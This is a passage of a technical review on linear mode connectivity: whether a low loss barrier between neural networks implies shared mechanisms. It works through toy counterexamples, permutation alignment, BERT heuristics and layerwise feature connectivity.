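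Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, show how much the result can depend on the search. They trained pairs of VGG-11 networks of standard width on CIFAR-10 and compared several ways of reordering the units. These are the averages over three pairs, with the loss computed after rescaling the outputs:

| | Test accuracy | Test loss |
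|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 86.7% | 0.393 |
| Midpoint, no alignment | 60.9% | 1.186 |
| Midpoint, weight matching | 80.4% | 0.585 |
| Midpoint, new method | 87.1% | 0.374 |

After weight matching, the networks had a clear barrier between them, which under the conjecture would have implied that they used different mechanisms. With a different ordering, the same networks had no barrier at the midpoint. The new method did slightly worse than weight matching on MNIST. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, at 32 times the standard width, the best midpoint accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 74.5% for the original networks. That small gap may be a real barrier, or a better search might close it.

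The new method looks for an order of units in which each network's activations have almost no effect when they pass through the other network's next layer, rather than pairing up similar units. Both computations can then run side by side in the mixture. With the same method, Ito and colleagues combined a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing by adding their weights. Such an alignment can help show that a barrier is avoidable, but it would be a poor test of whether two networks are alike.

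Some pairs of networks have a high barrier under every ordering of their hidden units, and Ainsworth and colleagues constructed an example. SGD would not normally find those weights, so the example does not contradict the conjecture that trained networks share a basin after reordering. But it means that low barriers between aligned networks depend on which solutions training finds, as well as on the architecture.

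It is still unclear whether the minimum barrier is high for large transformers. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models, rather than one layer, from random weights, aligned pairs were linearly connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large collections of text, the barrier remained after they tried many head orders and random seeds. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes more complex as models and datasets grow. They also point out that nobody knows the full set of symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and that even if someone did, there would generally be no way to certify that a given alignment is the best.

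## Does a low barrier guarantee a shared mechanism?

A low barrier does not guarantee a shared mechanism. Suppose every example has two cues, x₁ and x₂, that both equal the label y, which is 1 or −1. A linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is scored by squared loss. With weights (1, 0) it uses only x₁, and with weights (0, 1) it uses only x₂. Both fit the data perfectly. Any point on the line segment between these weights has the form (α, 1−α) and gives the output αy + (1−α)y = y, so it also fits perfectly and the barrier is zero.

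We can find out which cue a model uses by randomly setting one cue to 1 or −1. If we randomize x₂, the model with weights (0, 1) is off by 2 on half the examples, so its average squared loss is 2. The midpoint is off by 1 on half of them, so its loss is 0.5.

| Weights | Loss on the original data | Loss with x₂ random | Loss with x₁ random |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
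| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first model is invariant to x₂ and the last to x₁, so they are mechanistically dissimilar but linearly connected. There is no barrier even on the randomised data, because the midpoint's loss of 0.5 is below the endpoint average of 1. No dataset could produce a barrier, because the squared loss of a linear model is convex in its weights. Only testing the two models themselves on changed inputs reveals the difference.

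Lubana and colleagues accept this. They write that any two solutions of a linear system can be interpolated regardless of their mechanisms, but describe such exceptions as primarily theoretical. The deep classifiers mentioned earlier, which differ only in their last layer, are exceptions of the same kind.

### Differences outside the training data

The barrier on a dataset depends only on what the mixtures output for the examples in that dataset. If two cues always agree there, the loss can be the same at every point on the line between two networks that would classify a cow on sand differently.

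This is also possible when the networks have hidden layers. Take the same data and a network that computes

f(x) = x₁ + v·relu(x₁ − x₂) − v·relu(x₂ − x₁) = x₁ + v(x₁ − x₂).

With v = 0 the output is x₁, and with v = −1 it is x₂. On the original data x₁ and x₂ are equal, so both ReLU units output zero for every example and v has no effect. The networks with v = 0 and v = −1 are therefore linearly connected, with zero loss all along the line, but they give opposite answers whenever the cues disagree. The gradient of the loss with respect to v is also zero, so training on these examples leaves v unchanged, except that weight decay would pull it towards zero.

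A barrier on ordinary data can still be informative if networks that use different cues need different hidden units, because mixing their weights may then worsen the output even on ordinary examples. Whether mixing must have this effect depends on the architecture and the cues, and Lubana and colleagues try to answer this question with a theorem.

### The theorem for one hidden layer

The theorem is about networks of the form

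f(x) = (1/N) Σ relu(wᵢ·x),

where N is the number of hidden units. Training changes only the hidden weights wᵢ. The labels are 0 and 1, and zero loss means that the output equals the label exactly.

The data contain artificial cues of different complexity, measured by an even number K. For K = 0, one threshold separates the classes. For K = 4, the cue's values cluster around −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 (before rescaling), with label 1 at the even values and label 0 at the odd ones, so a classifier needs four thresholds. By the theorem described earlier, zero-loss networks that rely on cues of different complexity cannot be linearly connected, however their units are ordered.

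**Zero loss along the line forces the units to match.** Each unit's output is convex in α. It also equals a constant minus the sum of the other units' outputs, which makes it concave, so it must be a straight line in α. No unit can therefore switch on or off partway along the line, because that would bend its output upward.

For example, suppose there are two units and the label is 1. In network A the units receive 2 and −2, and in network B they receive −2 and 2. Both networks output (2 + 0)/2 = 1. At the midpoint each unit receives 0, so the output is 0 and the squared loss is 1. Swapping the units of network B removes this loss, which is why the theorem allows reordering.

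According to earlier work on simplicity bias, when several cues predict the label perfectly, gradient descent produces a network that is invariant to all but the simplest one. Lubana and colleagues restate this claim without proving it, but they test it. They trained networks with 512 hidden units on data in which a simple cue (K = 0) and a complex cue (K = 4) both predicted the label. Randomising the complex cue left the loss unchanged, while randomising the simple one made it about 20 times as high.

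This step lets the proof treat each network as relying on a single cue. It also implies that two networks trained on the same data will use the same cue, so getting a pair that differs requires training one of them on data where the simple cue is random. The BERT classifiers learned different heuristics from the same training data, so the theorem does not explain the barriers between them.

**Cues of different complexity need units that switch on at different rates.** According to the proof, a unit used for a cue of complexity K is on for a random example with probability 1/(2K). If the two networks rely on cues with different K, each unit in one network is on more often than its partner in the other. Some examples must then switch on one unit of the pair but not the other, however the units are matched. The proof states the formula without deriving it, and the formula is undefined at K =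 0, the complexity of the simple cue in the experiments.

A more serious problem is that no pair of networks can meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is only vacuously true. The network adds up ReLU units with positive output weights, so its output is a convex function of its input. Any cue with K = 2 or more has label 0 at −1 and 1, and label 1 at 0. A convex function that is zero at −1 and 1 cannot be above zero between them, so no network of this form can rely on such a cue alone and have zero loss. Two cues of different complexity cannot both have K = 0, so at least one network in any pair fails the conditions. The networks in the experiments did depend on the K = 4 cue, so they cannot have met the conditions exactly.

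### Output weights of both signs

A network needs some negative output weights to fit alternating bands, and ordinary networks have them. The argument about matching units fails for these networks, because one unit's upward bend can cancel another's downward bend.

Two networks can be linearly connected with zero barrier even if their hidden units don't match. Suppose we add two hidden units to any network, both with incoming weight u, and with output weights 1 and −1. They cancel, because relu(ux) − relu(ux) = 0. Now suppose networks A and B are identical except that u is 1 in A and −1 in B. The two units still share the same incoming weight at every point on the line between A and B, so they always cancel, the output never changes, and the barrier is zero. But for x = 1, both units are on in A and off in B. A therefore has two more active units than B for this input, and reordering the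 units can't change that.

Networks A and B compute the same function, so this example refutes the first step of the proof but not the theorem's conclusion. A second example refutes the conclusion for networks with output weights of both signs. Let a simple cue s equal the label, which is 0 or 1. Let a more complex cue c be 0 when the label is 1, and either −1 or 1 when the label is 0. Each network has three hidden units with fixed output weights 1, 1 and −2, and each unit may add a constant to its input.

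| | Unit 1 (output weight 1) | Unit 2 (output weight 1) | Unit 3 (output weight −2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | relu(s) | 0 | 0 | s |
| Network B | 0 | relu(c + 1) | relu(c) | relu(c + 1) − 2·relu(c) |

Network B outputs 0, 1 and 0 when c is −1, 0 and 1, so both networks have zero loss. The mixture scales the first unit's output by α and the outputs of the other two by 1−α, so the mixture outputs αy + (1−α)y = y. The barrier is therefore zero, although one network relies on a cue with one threshold and the other on a cue with two.

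This works because the two networks use separate sets of units. Training rarely divides the units so completely, but the very wide networks that Ito and colleagues mixed come closer to this, so a low barrier between such networks is weak evidence that they work alike.

The experiments still give some support to the idea that cues of different complexity produce a barrier. Lubana and colleagues found a barrier between a network that used the K = 0 cue and one that used the K = 4 cue, even after reordering the units. A network trained on both cues used only the simple one, and it was linearly connected to the network trained on the simple cue alone. But this finding concerns only the solutions that training reaches on one kind of artificial data, and there is no proof of it.

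Even the first step of the proof requires the loss along the line to be exactly zero. With 512 units, 51 of them could each fall 1 below a straight line at the midpoint, and the output would drop by only 0.1. That is a squared loss of about 0.01, which an experimenter would call a near-zero barrier. The argument also needs a loss such as squared error, which is zero only when the output equals the label. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. Their outputs can vary along the line while the loss stays low, so their units can switch.

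### Different cues of equal complexity

The theorem does not cover networks that rely on different cues of the same complexity, such as the two linear models above. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that such networks could be linearly connected, but they consider this case infeasible in practice. Gradient descent tends towards max-margin solutions, which separate the classes by the widest gap and use all the cues of equal complexity. On this argument, a network trained on data with both cues already uses both, and training another network on different data would not add a new mechanism.

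The two-cue model supports the first part of this argument but not the second. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on the original data changes w₁ and w₂ by equal amounts and ends at (0.5, 0.5), a model that uses both cues. If x₂ is random in the training data, gradient descent ends at (1, 0). Both models fit the original data perfectly, as does every mixture of them. On data where x₂ is random, the first model has a loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of 0. So training on two different datasets is enough to produce a linearly connected pair with different mechanisms. The planted-cue experiments also used different training data for their networks, but their cues, a box and a natural object, differ greatly in complexity.

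There is also no agreed way to count thresholds for natural cues. Nobody has shown whether an animal's shape and its fur texture are equally complex by this measure, so it is unclear which pairs of natural cues the theorem would cover, even if its proof were sound.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can replace a spurious cue with the desired one without crossing a barrier only if the two cues are similarly complex, and that in this case it may well pick up a spurious cue again.

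### How much linearly connected networks disagree

These examples are artificial, so we also need to know how much linearly connected networks differ after ordinary training. Yunis, Patel and colleagues extended spawning from two copies to many in *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks* (2022), and sampled random mixtures of all the copies. When they made the copies late enough, though still early in training, the mixtures almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy. Random steps of the same length away from a copy almost always raised the loss. The copies are therefore the corners of a many-sided region of low loss.

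They then measured the share of training images that every corner of a region labelled correctly. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in two ways, and both times this share was well below the corners' average accuracy. The share that the corners of all the regions labelled correctly was lower still. Mixtures inside a region were more accurate than its corners, so the improvement did not come from images that all the corners already got right. They conclude that the ability to interpolate between networks is "only loosely related to functional similarity".

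This conclusion rests on networks that fit their training data imperfectly. ResNet-20 fitted almost all of its training images, so its corners had little room to disagree, and they shared over 99% of their correct predictions. The number of images that all the networks get right also depends on how many networks are compared. If five networks each label 70% of the images correctly and make their errors independently, all five are right on about 17% of the images. With ten networks, the figure is about 3%. The images that all regions get right are a subset of those that any one region gets right, so the lower figure across regions is weak evidence by itself. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of networks from one region and from several.

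Hepburn and colleagues argue that agreement on errors measures diversity more precisely than overall agreement. Their linearly connected pairs of networks shared more errors than pairs from different random starts, but neither kind of agreement shows which cues the networks used. Two networks that both rely on an animal's shape can misclassify different blurry photographs, so networks that disagree on ordinary images may still share a mechanism.

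Later work has not independently repeated the count by Yunis and colleagues. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reprints it and adds a possible explanation for how linearly connected networks can still differ in many predictions. These networks share a small number of top singular vectors, the directions in which a layer's weights act most strongly, but agree little beyond them.

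Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, made a better-controlled comparison. They trained sets of networks and averaged the outputs within each set. The gain over a single network's accuracy is a rough measure of how much the networks' mistakes differ. These are their results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs:

| Set of networks | Linearly connected | Average single accuracy | Accuracy of averaged outputs | Gain (points) |
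|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | no | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.7 |
| Copies of one partly trained network | yes | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.4 |
| Copies that also imitate independent networks | yes | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.2 |
| Trained independently, with the same kind of imitation | no | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.2 |

One network was trained to imitate another by distillation, which means matching the other's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. Random mixtures of all the copies were as accurate as the copies themselves, but mixtures of the independent networks lost 68 points.

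Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains networks diverse enough to nearly match a set of independent networks, but their stronger ensembles seem to come mainly from better members rather than from greater diversity. Imitation made each copy about 1.8 points more accurate, but the gain from averaging the copies was slightly smaller with imitation than without it, for both ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, averaging copies trained without imitation gave about half the gain of averaging independent networks. Lion and colleagues' measure of diversity also fell as the networks became better connected. A low barrier therefore goes with similar predictions, but the predictions still differ a good deal.

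Searching directly for connected networks can avoid the trade-off. *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021) trained a whole line of weights at once on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and then took two networks from points just beyond its ends. The two were linearly connected, yet their averaged outputs were at least as accurate as those of two independently trained networks, which are separated by a high barrier. The search took 300 epochs instead of 100, and ordinary training may never reach such a pair.

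Unlike these studies, the experiments on heuristics and planted boxes tested for a specific cue. The BERT classifiers in the larger cluster differed in how much they relied on word overlap, though none clearly ignored it.

Lubana and colleagues come closer to a counterexample in a deep network. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a box on 60% of the images, then froze all the layers except the last and retrained that layer on 2,500 clean images. Because only the last layer changed, there is no barrier between the retrained network and the original. With the box in a random position, the retrained network's accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 17.5% for a network whose layers had all been gently fine-tuned. When a random picture replaced the one under the box, the retrained network's predictions still followed the box 57.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the gently fine-tuned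 network. If gentle fine-tuning leaves the original behaviour almost unchanged, as they report, then retraining the last layer substantially reduced the network's reliance on the box without creating a barrier.

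## Does a low barrier show only that two networks share a training history?

Most pairs of deep networks that are linearly connected without any reordering of units were a single network for part of their training. This shared training might explain many of the results so far. It may leave two networks in the same region of weight space and also lead them to use the same cues. Low barriers and shared mechanisms would then occur together without either depending on the other, and measuring the barrier would add nothing to the information in the training log.

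To separate the two explanations, we need to compare pairs of networks with the same training history. If only history matters, these pairs should have similar barriers whether or not the two networks use the same cues. If mechanism matters too, a barrier should appear mainly between networks that use different cues.

### How long copies must train together

Frankle and colleagues repeated their spawning procedure for many values of k, the number of steps before the copies split. At k = 0, the error halfway between the copies rose to that of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Copies that split a little later stayed connected, by the 2% test on test error:

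| Network | Images | Earliest split that left copies connected | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0 steps | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

On training images, ResNet-50 needed a later split, and the Inception-v3 copies were not connected at any split that Frankle and colleagues tried.

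Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the pattern by itself. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule at the split and trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run. The barriers were the same as before, so they depend on the network's state at the split, not on the remaining training time. *Model Merging* (2026) similarly describes the result as a point after which training leads to a fixed, linearly connected region.

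Their pruning experiments are harder to explain by shared training history alone. They removed the smallest weights from a trained network, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and retrained this sparse subnetwork. With the standard learning rate, it was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network for ResNet-20 and 2.8 points less for VGG-16. With a lower rate, or one that rose gradually, the gap was at most 0.2 points. The sparse networks matched the full ones only when two copies of them, trained with different batch orders, were linearly connected. So even among copies with identical starting weights, connectivity went with higher accuracy. But the learning rate also differed, and nobody tested which cues the networks used.

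### Fine-tuned copies of one image classifier

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* applied the same reasoning to pre-trained networks by fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. There was no barrier between two networks fine-tuned on the same task, but there was one between two networks trained on it from scratch, even if they began from the same random weights.

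The fine-tuned pairs also agreed more often on which images they got wrong. On X-rays, the study scored the similarity of two networks' features from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same up to rotation and scale). Two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82 in the first block of layers and 0.16 in the last. Two networks trained from scratch scored below 0.01 everywhere except the last block, where they scored 0.04. Because a shared start, similar features and similar mistakes all occurred together with a low barrier, we can't tell which of them explains the barrier.

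The shared start does not explain all of the similarity. In every block, the two fine-tuned networks resembled each other more than they resembled the pre-trained network they came from. On X-rays, fine-tuning moved a network about 237 units from its starting point in weight space, but the two networks ended up only 200 units apart. If they had moved in unrelated directions, they would have been about 336 units apart. They must have moved partly in the same direction, probably because they learned similar things from the same images. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights alike, could account for some of this shared movement.

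Sharing a history does not guarantee a low barrier either. The X-ray networks trained from scratch began to overfit partway through training, so the study compared each one's best saved state with its final state. There was a small barrier between the two, although both came from the same training run. Distance was also a poor guide to barriers in this case. There was a barrier between two networks trained from scratch on X-rays, although they were only 28% further apart than two fine-tuned ones.

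### Curvature between connected copies

Two copies may have no loss barrier between them and still be separated in a way that matters for training. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and with a much deeper network on CIFAR-100. Along the line between the copies, they measured the loss and its curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in the steepest direction. The loss barrier shrank quickly as the split moved later, but the curvature still peaked between the copies when the barrier had almost gone.

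Curvature matters because the random choice of batches constantly jostles the weights. Suppose the loss near the floor of a valley is

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²,

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from the floor and g(y) is the curvature. The loss on the floor is zero for every y. Noise of strength T spreads x around the floor with variance T/g(y). The slope of the loss along y is ½g′(y)x², which averages to ½T·g′(y)/g(y). The network therefore moves along the valley as if it were on a slope of height (T/2)·ln g(y), which pushes it towards flatter stretches. (Di Carlo and colleagues give T·ln g(y), having dropped a factor of one half, but the direction of the push is the same.) If the curvature at one place is four times that at another, the network is half as likely to be there, even though the loss at the two places is equal.

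To see whether real networks behave like this, they placed image classifiers at points along curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks. They then continued training, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The classifiers drifted towards the nearer end, sometimes even though the loss rose slightly on the way. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which make training noisier. The drift was also stronger with momentum or with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight.

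This would help to explain why an early split has lasting effects. A copy can settle at one end of a line along which the loss is flat and be very unlikely to move along it, so a zero barrier does not mean that further training would turn one copy into the other. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that curvature may also separate networks that generalise well from those that overfit, but they did not test this or check which cues their copies used. If copies that split late use different cues, measuring the curvature between them might reveal the difference when the loss barrier does not.

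### The optimiser

Two networks' training histories can also differ in the optimiser used. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the usual choice for language models, with Muon, a newer method that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Both apply weight decay of some strength λ. According to earlier work, if AdamW settles on a solution, no single weight in it is larger than 1/λ, and if Muon does, no weight matrix stretches any input by more than a factor of 1/λ. The two optimisers therefore tend towards different kinds of solution to the same problem.

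For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the zero-loss solutions that satisfy either limit form one connected set if the layer is wide enough. For Muon, a width of 4P units is enough, where P is the number of ways a hidden unit can be on for some training examples and off for the rest. With only 100 examples and 10 input features, that is more than 10 trillion units. The connecting paths may bend, so the theorem does not imply linear connectivity. They also construct a case in a narrow network where two solutions from the same optimiser can be connected at zero loss, but every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution crosses a barrier.

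They also trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model. Models trained separately with the same optimiser had a substantial barrier on the straight line between them, although other paths between them kept the loss low. AdamW left a few directions in the weight matrices much stronger than the rest, while Muon spread the strength more evenly. Along the low-loss paths from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the weights changed gradually from the first pattern to the second.

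None of these experiments tested for a cue, but they show that a barrier could result from the form an optimiser gives the weights. We can therefore attribute a barrier between networks with different cues to the cue only if the networks share an optimiser.

### How BERT copies settle into a basin

The BERT classifiers are the best evidence against the claim that training history explains everything. They all started from the same pre-trained weights and followed the same recipe, yet barriers separated some of them, and on MNLI those barriers partly matched the heuristics they used. Juneja and colleagues also tested whether classifiers in the smaller cluster only needed more training to join the larger one. They measured the convexity gaps between all 100 paraphrase classifiers at three stages of fine-tuning and tracked each network's position relative to the centres of the two clusters.

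Networks from the smaller cluster that were near the boundary tended to drift towards the larger cluster. Those nearer the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre. Juneja and colleagues conclude that basins can trap a training run, and that it may be possible to predict early in training which heuristic a network will end up with.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. In the standard BERT recipe the learning rate falls towards zero, so networks would have become less likely to change cluster late in training even if nothing trapped them. Restarting the learning rate, as Frankle and colleagues did in their control, would show whether central networks can leave their clusters. The prediction of heuristics also relies on the paraphrase task, where the clusters differed very little on the sentences designed to test word overlap.

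The BERT copies also did not start out identical, because each had its own random output layer. Training that layer first made their starts more similar and removed most of the barriers, but the differences in strategy remained, as we would expect if a low barrier showed only a shared training history.

### Shared start against shared cue

The table sorts the experiments that tested for a cue by result. Two networks count as sharing a start if they continued from the same weights after some training, so copies that share only random starting weights count as separate.

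| | Same cue or heuristic | Different cue or heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared start** | **Low barrier:** BERT copies that both do well, or both do badly, on HANS (Juneja and colleagues); classifiers that still use a planted box after gentle fine-tuning (Lubana and colleagues) | **Barrier:** most pairs of BERT copies from opposite ends of the HANS scores (Juneja and colleagues); classifiers that stopped using the box during fine-tuning (Lubana and colleagues). **Low barrier:** a classifier that relied less on the box after only its last layer was retrained (Lubana and colleagues); probably also BERT copies that trained the output layer first (Juneja and colleagues) |
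| **Separate start** | **Low barrier, after reordering where needed:** networks with one hidden layer on artificial data (Lubana and colleagues) | **Barrier, even after reordering:** networks with one hidden layer using cues of different complexity; image classifiers trained with and without the box (Lubana and colleagues) |

The top row is evidence that shared history doesn't fully explain barriers, because barriers vary among networks that share a starting point. But some networks in that row rely on different cues and still have a low barrier between them, so a shared starting point can keep networks connected after their strategies diverge. In this row, only the BERT copies differ in strategy without a deliberate difference in training data or learning rate.

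The cell for separate starts and the same cue has the least evidence. It contains only small networks trained on artificial data, so the image classifiers trained with and without the box still lack a control. Many of the independently trained image classifiers with barriers between them may belong in this cell, since Scimeca and colleagues found that random starts made little difference to which cues their networks preferred, but nobody has tested which cues these classifiers use. The table also leaves out the experiments on splitting times, curvature and optimisers because nobody has tested the cues used by the networks in them.

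### What a crossed experiment would hold fixed

To fill all four cells, an experiment would have to vary the start and the cue separately, for example by using the planted boxes. Every network would first train on images without boxes. Pairs with a shared start would be copies of one such network, and pairs with separate starts would come from different random weights. All the networks would then train for the same number of steps on images with boxes. For some networks the box's position would match the class, and for others it would be random, so they would learn to ignore it.

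Networks trained on different cues would necessarily have seen different data, and Hepburn and colleagues found that even training two networks on random halves of one dataset can produce a barrier. For a fair comparison, each network should therefore train on its own random half of the images, including in pairs that share a cue. All networks should use the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay and width, and every pair should go through the same search for the best order of units. The distance between networks can't be fixed in advance, but researchers could compare pairs that end up equally far apart.

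The barrier should be measured on new images whose boxes match the class, on which both kinds of network do well. Testing on a separate set with randomly placed boxes would show how much each network relies on the boxes. If history alone matters, barriers between copies of one network should be similar whether or not the copies use the same cue. Repeating the experiment with the copies split later would show whether the effect of the cue persists after a longer shared history.

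A version of this experiment with BERT would not need different training data. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* interpolated between BERT models pre-trained from different random weights. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of each model on MNLI and score them on HANS. The copies would acquire their heuristics by chance, so some pairs would have similar heuristics and others would not, both among copies of the same pre-trained model and between copies of two different models.

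## What does linear connectivity of the features at every layer add?

A barrier measures only the loss of each mixture of two networks, so it doesn't show what happens inside the mixture. Layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC), which Zhou and colleagues introduced, relates the mixture's features to those of the two networks at every layer. It explains well why some mixtures work, but it is weak evidence that the two networks share a mechanism, because networks that use different cues or solve different tasks can also satisfy it.

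Write f⁽ˡ⁾(θ) for the features in layer l of a network with weights θ, that is, the outputs of the layer's units after the ReLU function. Two networks satisfy LLFC on a dataset if, for every layer l and every α between 0 and 1, there is a positive number c such that

c·f⁽ˡ⁾(αθA + (1−α)θB) = α·f⁽ˡ⁾(θA) + (1−α)·f⁽ˡ⁾(θB).

Layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC) compares the features of a network with mixed weights to a mix of the two original networks' features. Suppose a layer has two units, and for some image they output (4, 0) in network A and (2, 2) in network B. The even blend of these features is (3, 1). For this layer and image, LLFC holds at α = 0.5 if the network with evenly mixed weights outputs (3, 1) or a rescaled version such as (2.7, 0.9), but not if it outputs (2, 2).

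Two networks can satisfy LLFC and still have a loss barrier because LLFC allows a scaling factor c. For the earlier two-unit network and its copy with units rescaled by 4, the midpoint network outputs 1.5625x and the average of the two outputs is x. LLFC therefore holds with c = 0.64, but the squared loss has a barrier of 0.32.

### The cosine test

Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the mixture's features and the blend for each test image and layer, at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. As a baseline, they computed the cosine similarity between the features of A and B, because if those were nearly identical, any blend would match the mixture trivially.

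They tested pairs that spawning or permutation alignment had made linearly connected:

| Network | Images | Source of the connected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | MNIST | spawning from the random start; activation or weight matching |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | CIFAR-10 | activation or weight matching |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | spawning after 5 of 160 epochs |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | spawning after 5 of 160 epochs; weight matching at 32 times the usual width |
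| ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet | spawning after 14 of 90 epochs |

In nearly all layers, the mixture's features pointed almost exactly in the direction of the blend, although the features of A and B clearly differed. The factor c was close to 1 in most cases. Independently trained networks with a barrier between them did far worse on the same test. Zhou and colleagues conclude that LLFC appears whenever two networks are linearly connected. But their pairs all came from spawning or alignment, which both tend to bring the two sets of weights close together.

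### From features to errors

If LLFC holds at the output layer and each network mislabels at most a share ε of the examples, the mixture's error is at most 2ε. Under LLFC, the mixture's scores equal a blend of the two networks' scores multiplied by a positive number, which does not change their order. A classifier picks the label with the highest score. If both networks label an example correctly, the correct label has the highest score in both, and therefore in the blend, so the mixture labels it correctly too. The mixture can fail only on examples where at least one network fails, and those make up at most 2ε of the dataset.

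This bound is loose. Two of the ResNet-20 networks had test errors of 8.69% and 8.58%, so LLFC alone guarantees only that their mixture's error is at most 17.3%, far outside the 2% threshold of Frankle and colleagues. If the two networks misclassify the same images, the bound drops to about the error of one network. When c is 1 at the output layer, the mixture's outputs are a weighted average of the two networks' outputs, so the barrier is zero for the usual convex loss functions.

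Both arguments use only the output layer. The earlier layers matter because they explain how the outputs come to blend in this way.

### Why the features blend

A layer multiplies the previous layer's features H by its weights W, adds its offsets b, and applies ReLU. The values just before ReLU are the layer's pre-activations. Suppose that the mixture's features in the previous layer are already the blend αHA + (1−α)HB. Leaving out the offsets, which blend exactly, its next pre-activations are

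(αWA + (1−α)WB)(αHA + (1−α)HB) = α²WAHA + α(1−α)(WAHB + WBHA) + (1−α)²WBHB.

The blend of the two networks' own pre-activations is αWAHA + (1−α)WBHB. Subtracting the second from the first gives

mixture − blend = −α(1−α)(WA − WB)(HA − HB).

For example, take one weight and one feature, with WA = 2, WB = 1, HA = 3 and HB = 1. At the midpoint the mixture computes 1.5 × 2 = 3, while the blend is (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. The difference is −0.5, which matches the formula: −¼ × 1 × 2 = −0.5.

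The mismatch disappears if (WA − WB)(HA − HB) = 0. Zhou and colleagues call this condition commutativity because it is equivalent to WAHA + WBHB = WAHB + WBHA, so the networks can exchange features without changing the sum. It holds if the two layers have equal weights or receive equal features, but it can also hold when both the weights and the features differ. It always holds in the first layer, since both networks receive the same image.

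ReLU must also act linearly between the two networks, a condition that Zhou and colleagues call weak additivity:

relu(αa + (1−α)b) = α·relu(a) + (1−α)·relu(b).

If a ReLU unit's pre-activation is 2 in A and 1 in B, then at the midpoint, averaging the pre-activations before applying the ReLU gives 1.5, and so does averaging the ReLU outputs. If the pre-activation is 2 in A and −1 in B, averaging before the ReLU gives 0.5 and averaging after it gives 1. Weak additivity therefore holds exactly when each unit is on for the same examples in both networks, apart from pre-activations of exactly zero.

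If both conditions hold in every layer, we can repeat the argument from the first layer to the last, and the mixture's features equal the blend at every layer with c = 1. Zhou and colleagues prove this. They keep c in the definition because real networks meet the conditions only approximately and the errors build up from layer to layer.

To check commutativity, they measured the squared distance between the two sides of the equation, divided by the product of their lengths. It was negligible compared with the same measure for the weights or the features. This comparison is not very demanding, because two moderate differences multiply into a small one. Suppose a weight and the feature it multiplies are both 1.15 in A and 0.85 in B. The measure is then about 0.09 for the weights and for the features, but only 0.002 for commutativity. Their comparison with independently trained ResNet-20 networks,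 which violated commutativity far more, is better evidence.

Approximate weak additivity is also less remarkable than it seems. Ito and colleagues prove that for two lists of numbers drawn independently from a bell curve, the cosine similarity between the ReLU of their sum and the sum of their ReLUs approaches 0.93 as the lists grow. Much of ReLU's apparent linearity could therefore occur between networks that have nothing in common.

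The formula also explains why permutation alignment works. Weight matching shrinks one factor of the product, WA − WB, and activation matching shrinks the other, HA − HB. Zhou and colleagues considered minimising the product directly, but showed that this includes an NP-hard problem and left the minimisation open.

The product can also vanish while both factors are large. If WA − WB acts on only a few directions, HA − HB can lie in the others. Zhou and colleagues found that trained weights and features are approximately low-rank, so this is possible. They suggest that alignment fails in narrow networks, and early in training, because the weights are not low-rank relative to the layer's width. For narrow networks, Ainsworth and colleagues had instead suspected that the search missed the right order of neurons, or that symmetries other than reordering were involved.

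### LLFC between networks that use different cues

LLFC compares the mixture with the two networks, but not the networks with each other. Two networks with identical features would satisfy it trivially, and the baseline in the cosine test excludes that case. LLFC is therefore interesting only for pairs whose features differ.

Any two linear models with one layer satisfy LLFC exactly, with c = 1. This includes the two earlier models, one using only the cue x₁ and the other only x₂. Deep networks that differ only in their last layer also satisfy it exactly, because HA = HB where the weights differ. For example, the ResNet-18 relied much less on the planted box after Lubana and colleagues retrained its last layer, yet it satisfies LLFC with the original at every layer. LLFC is therefore not sufficient for a shared mechanism.

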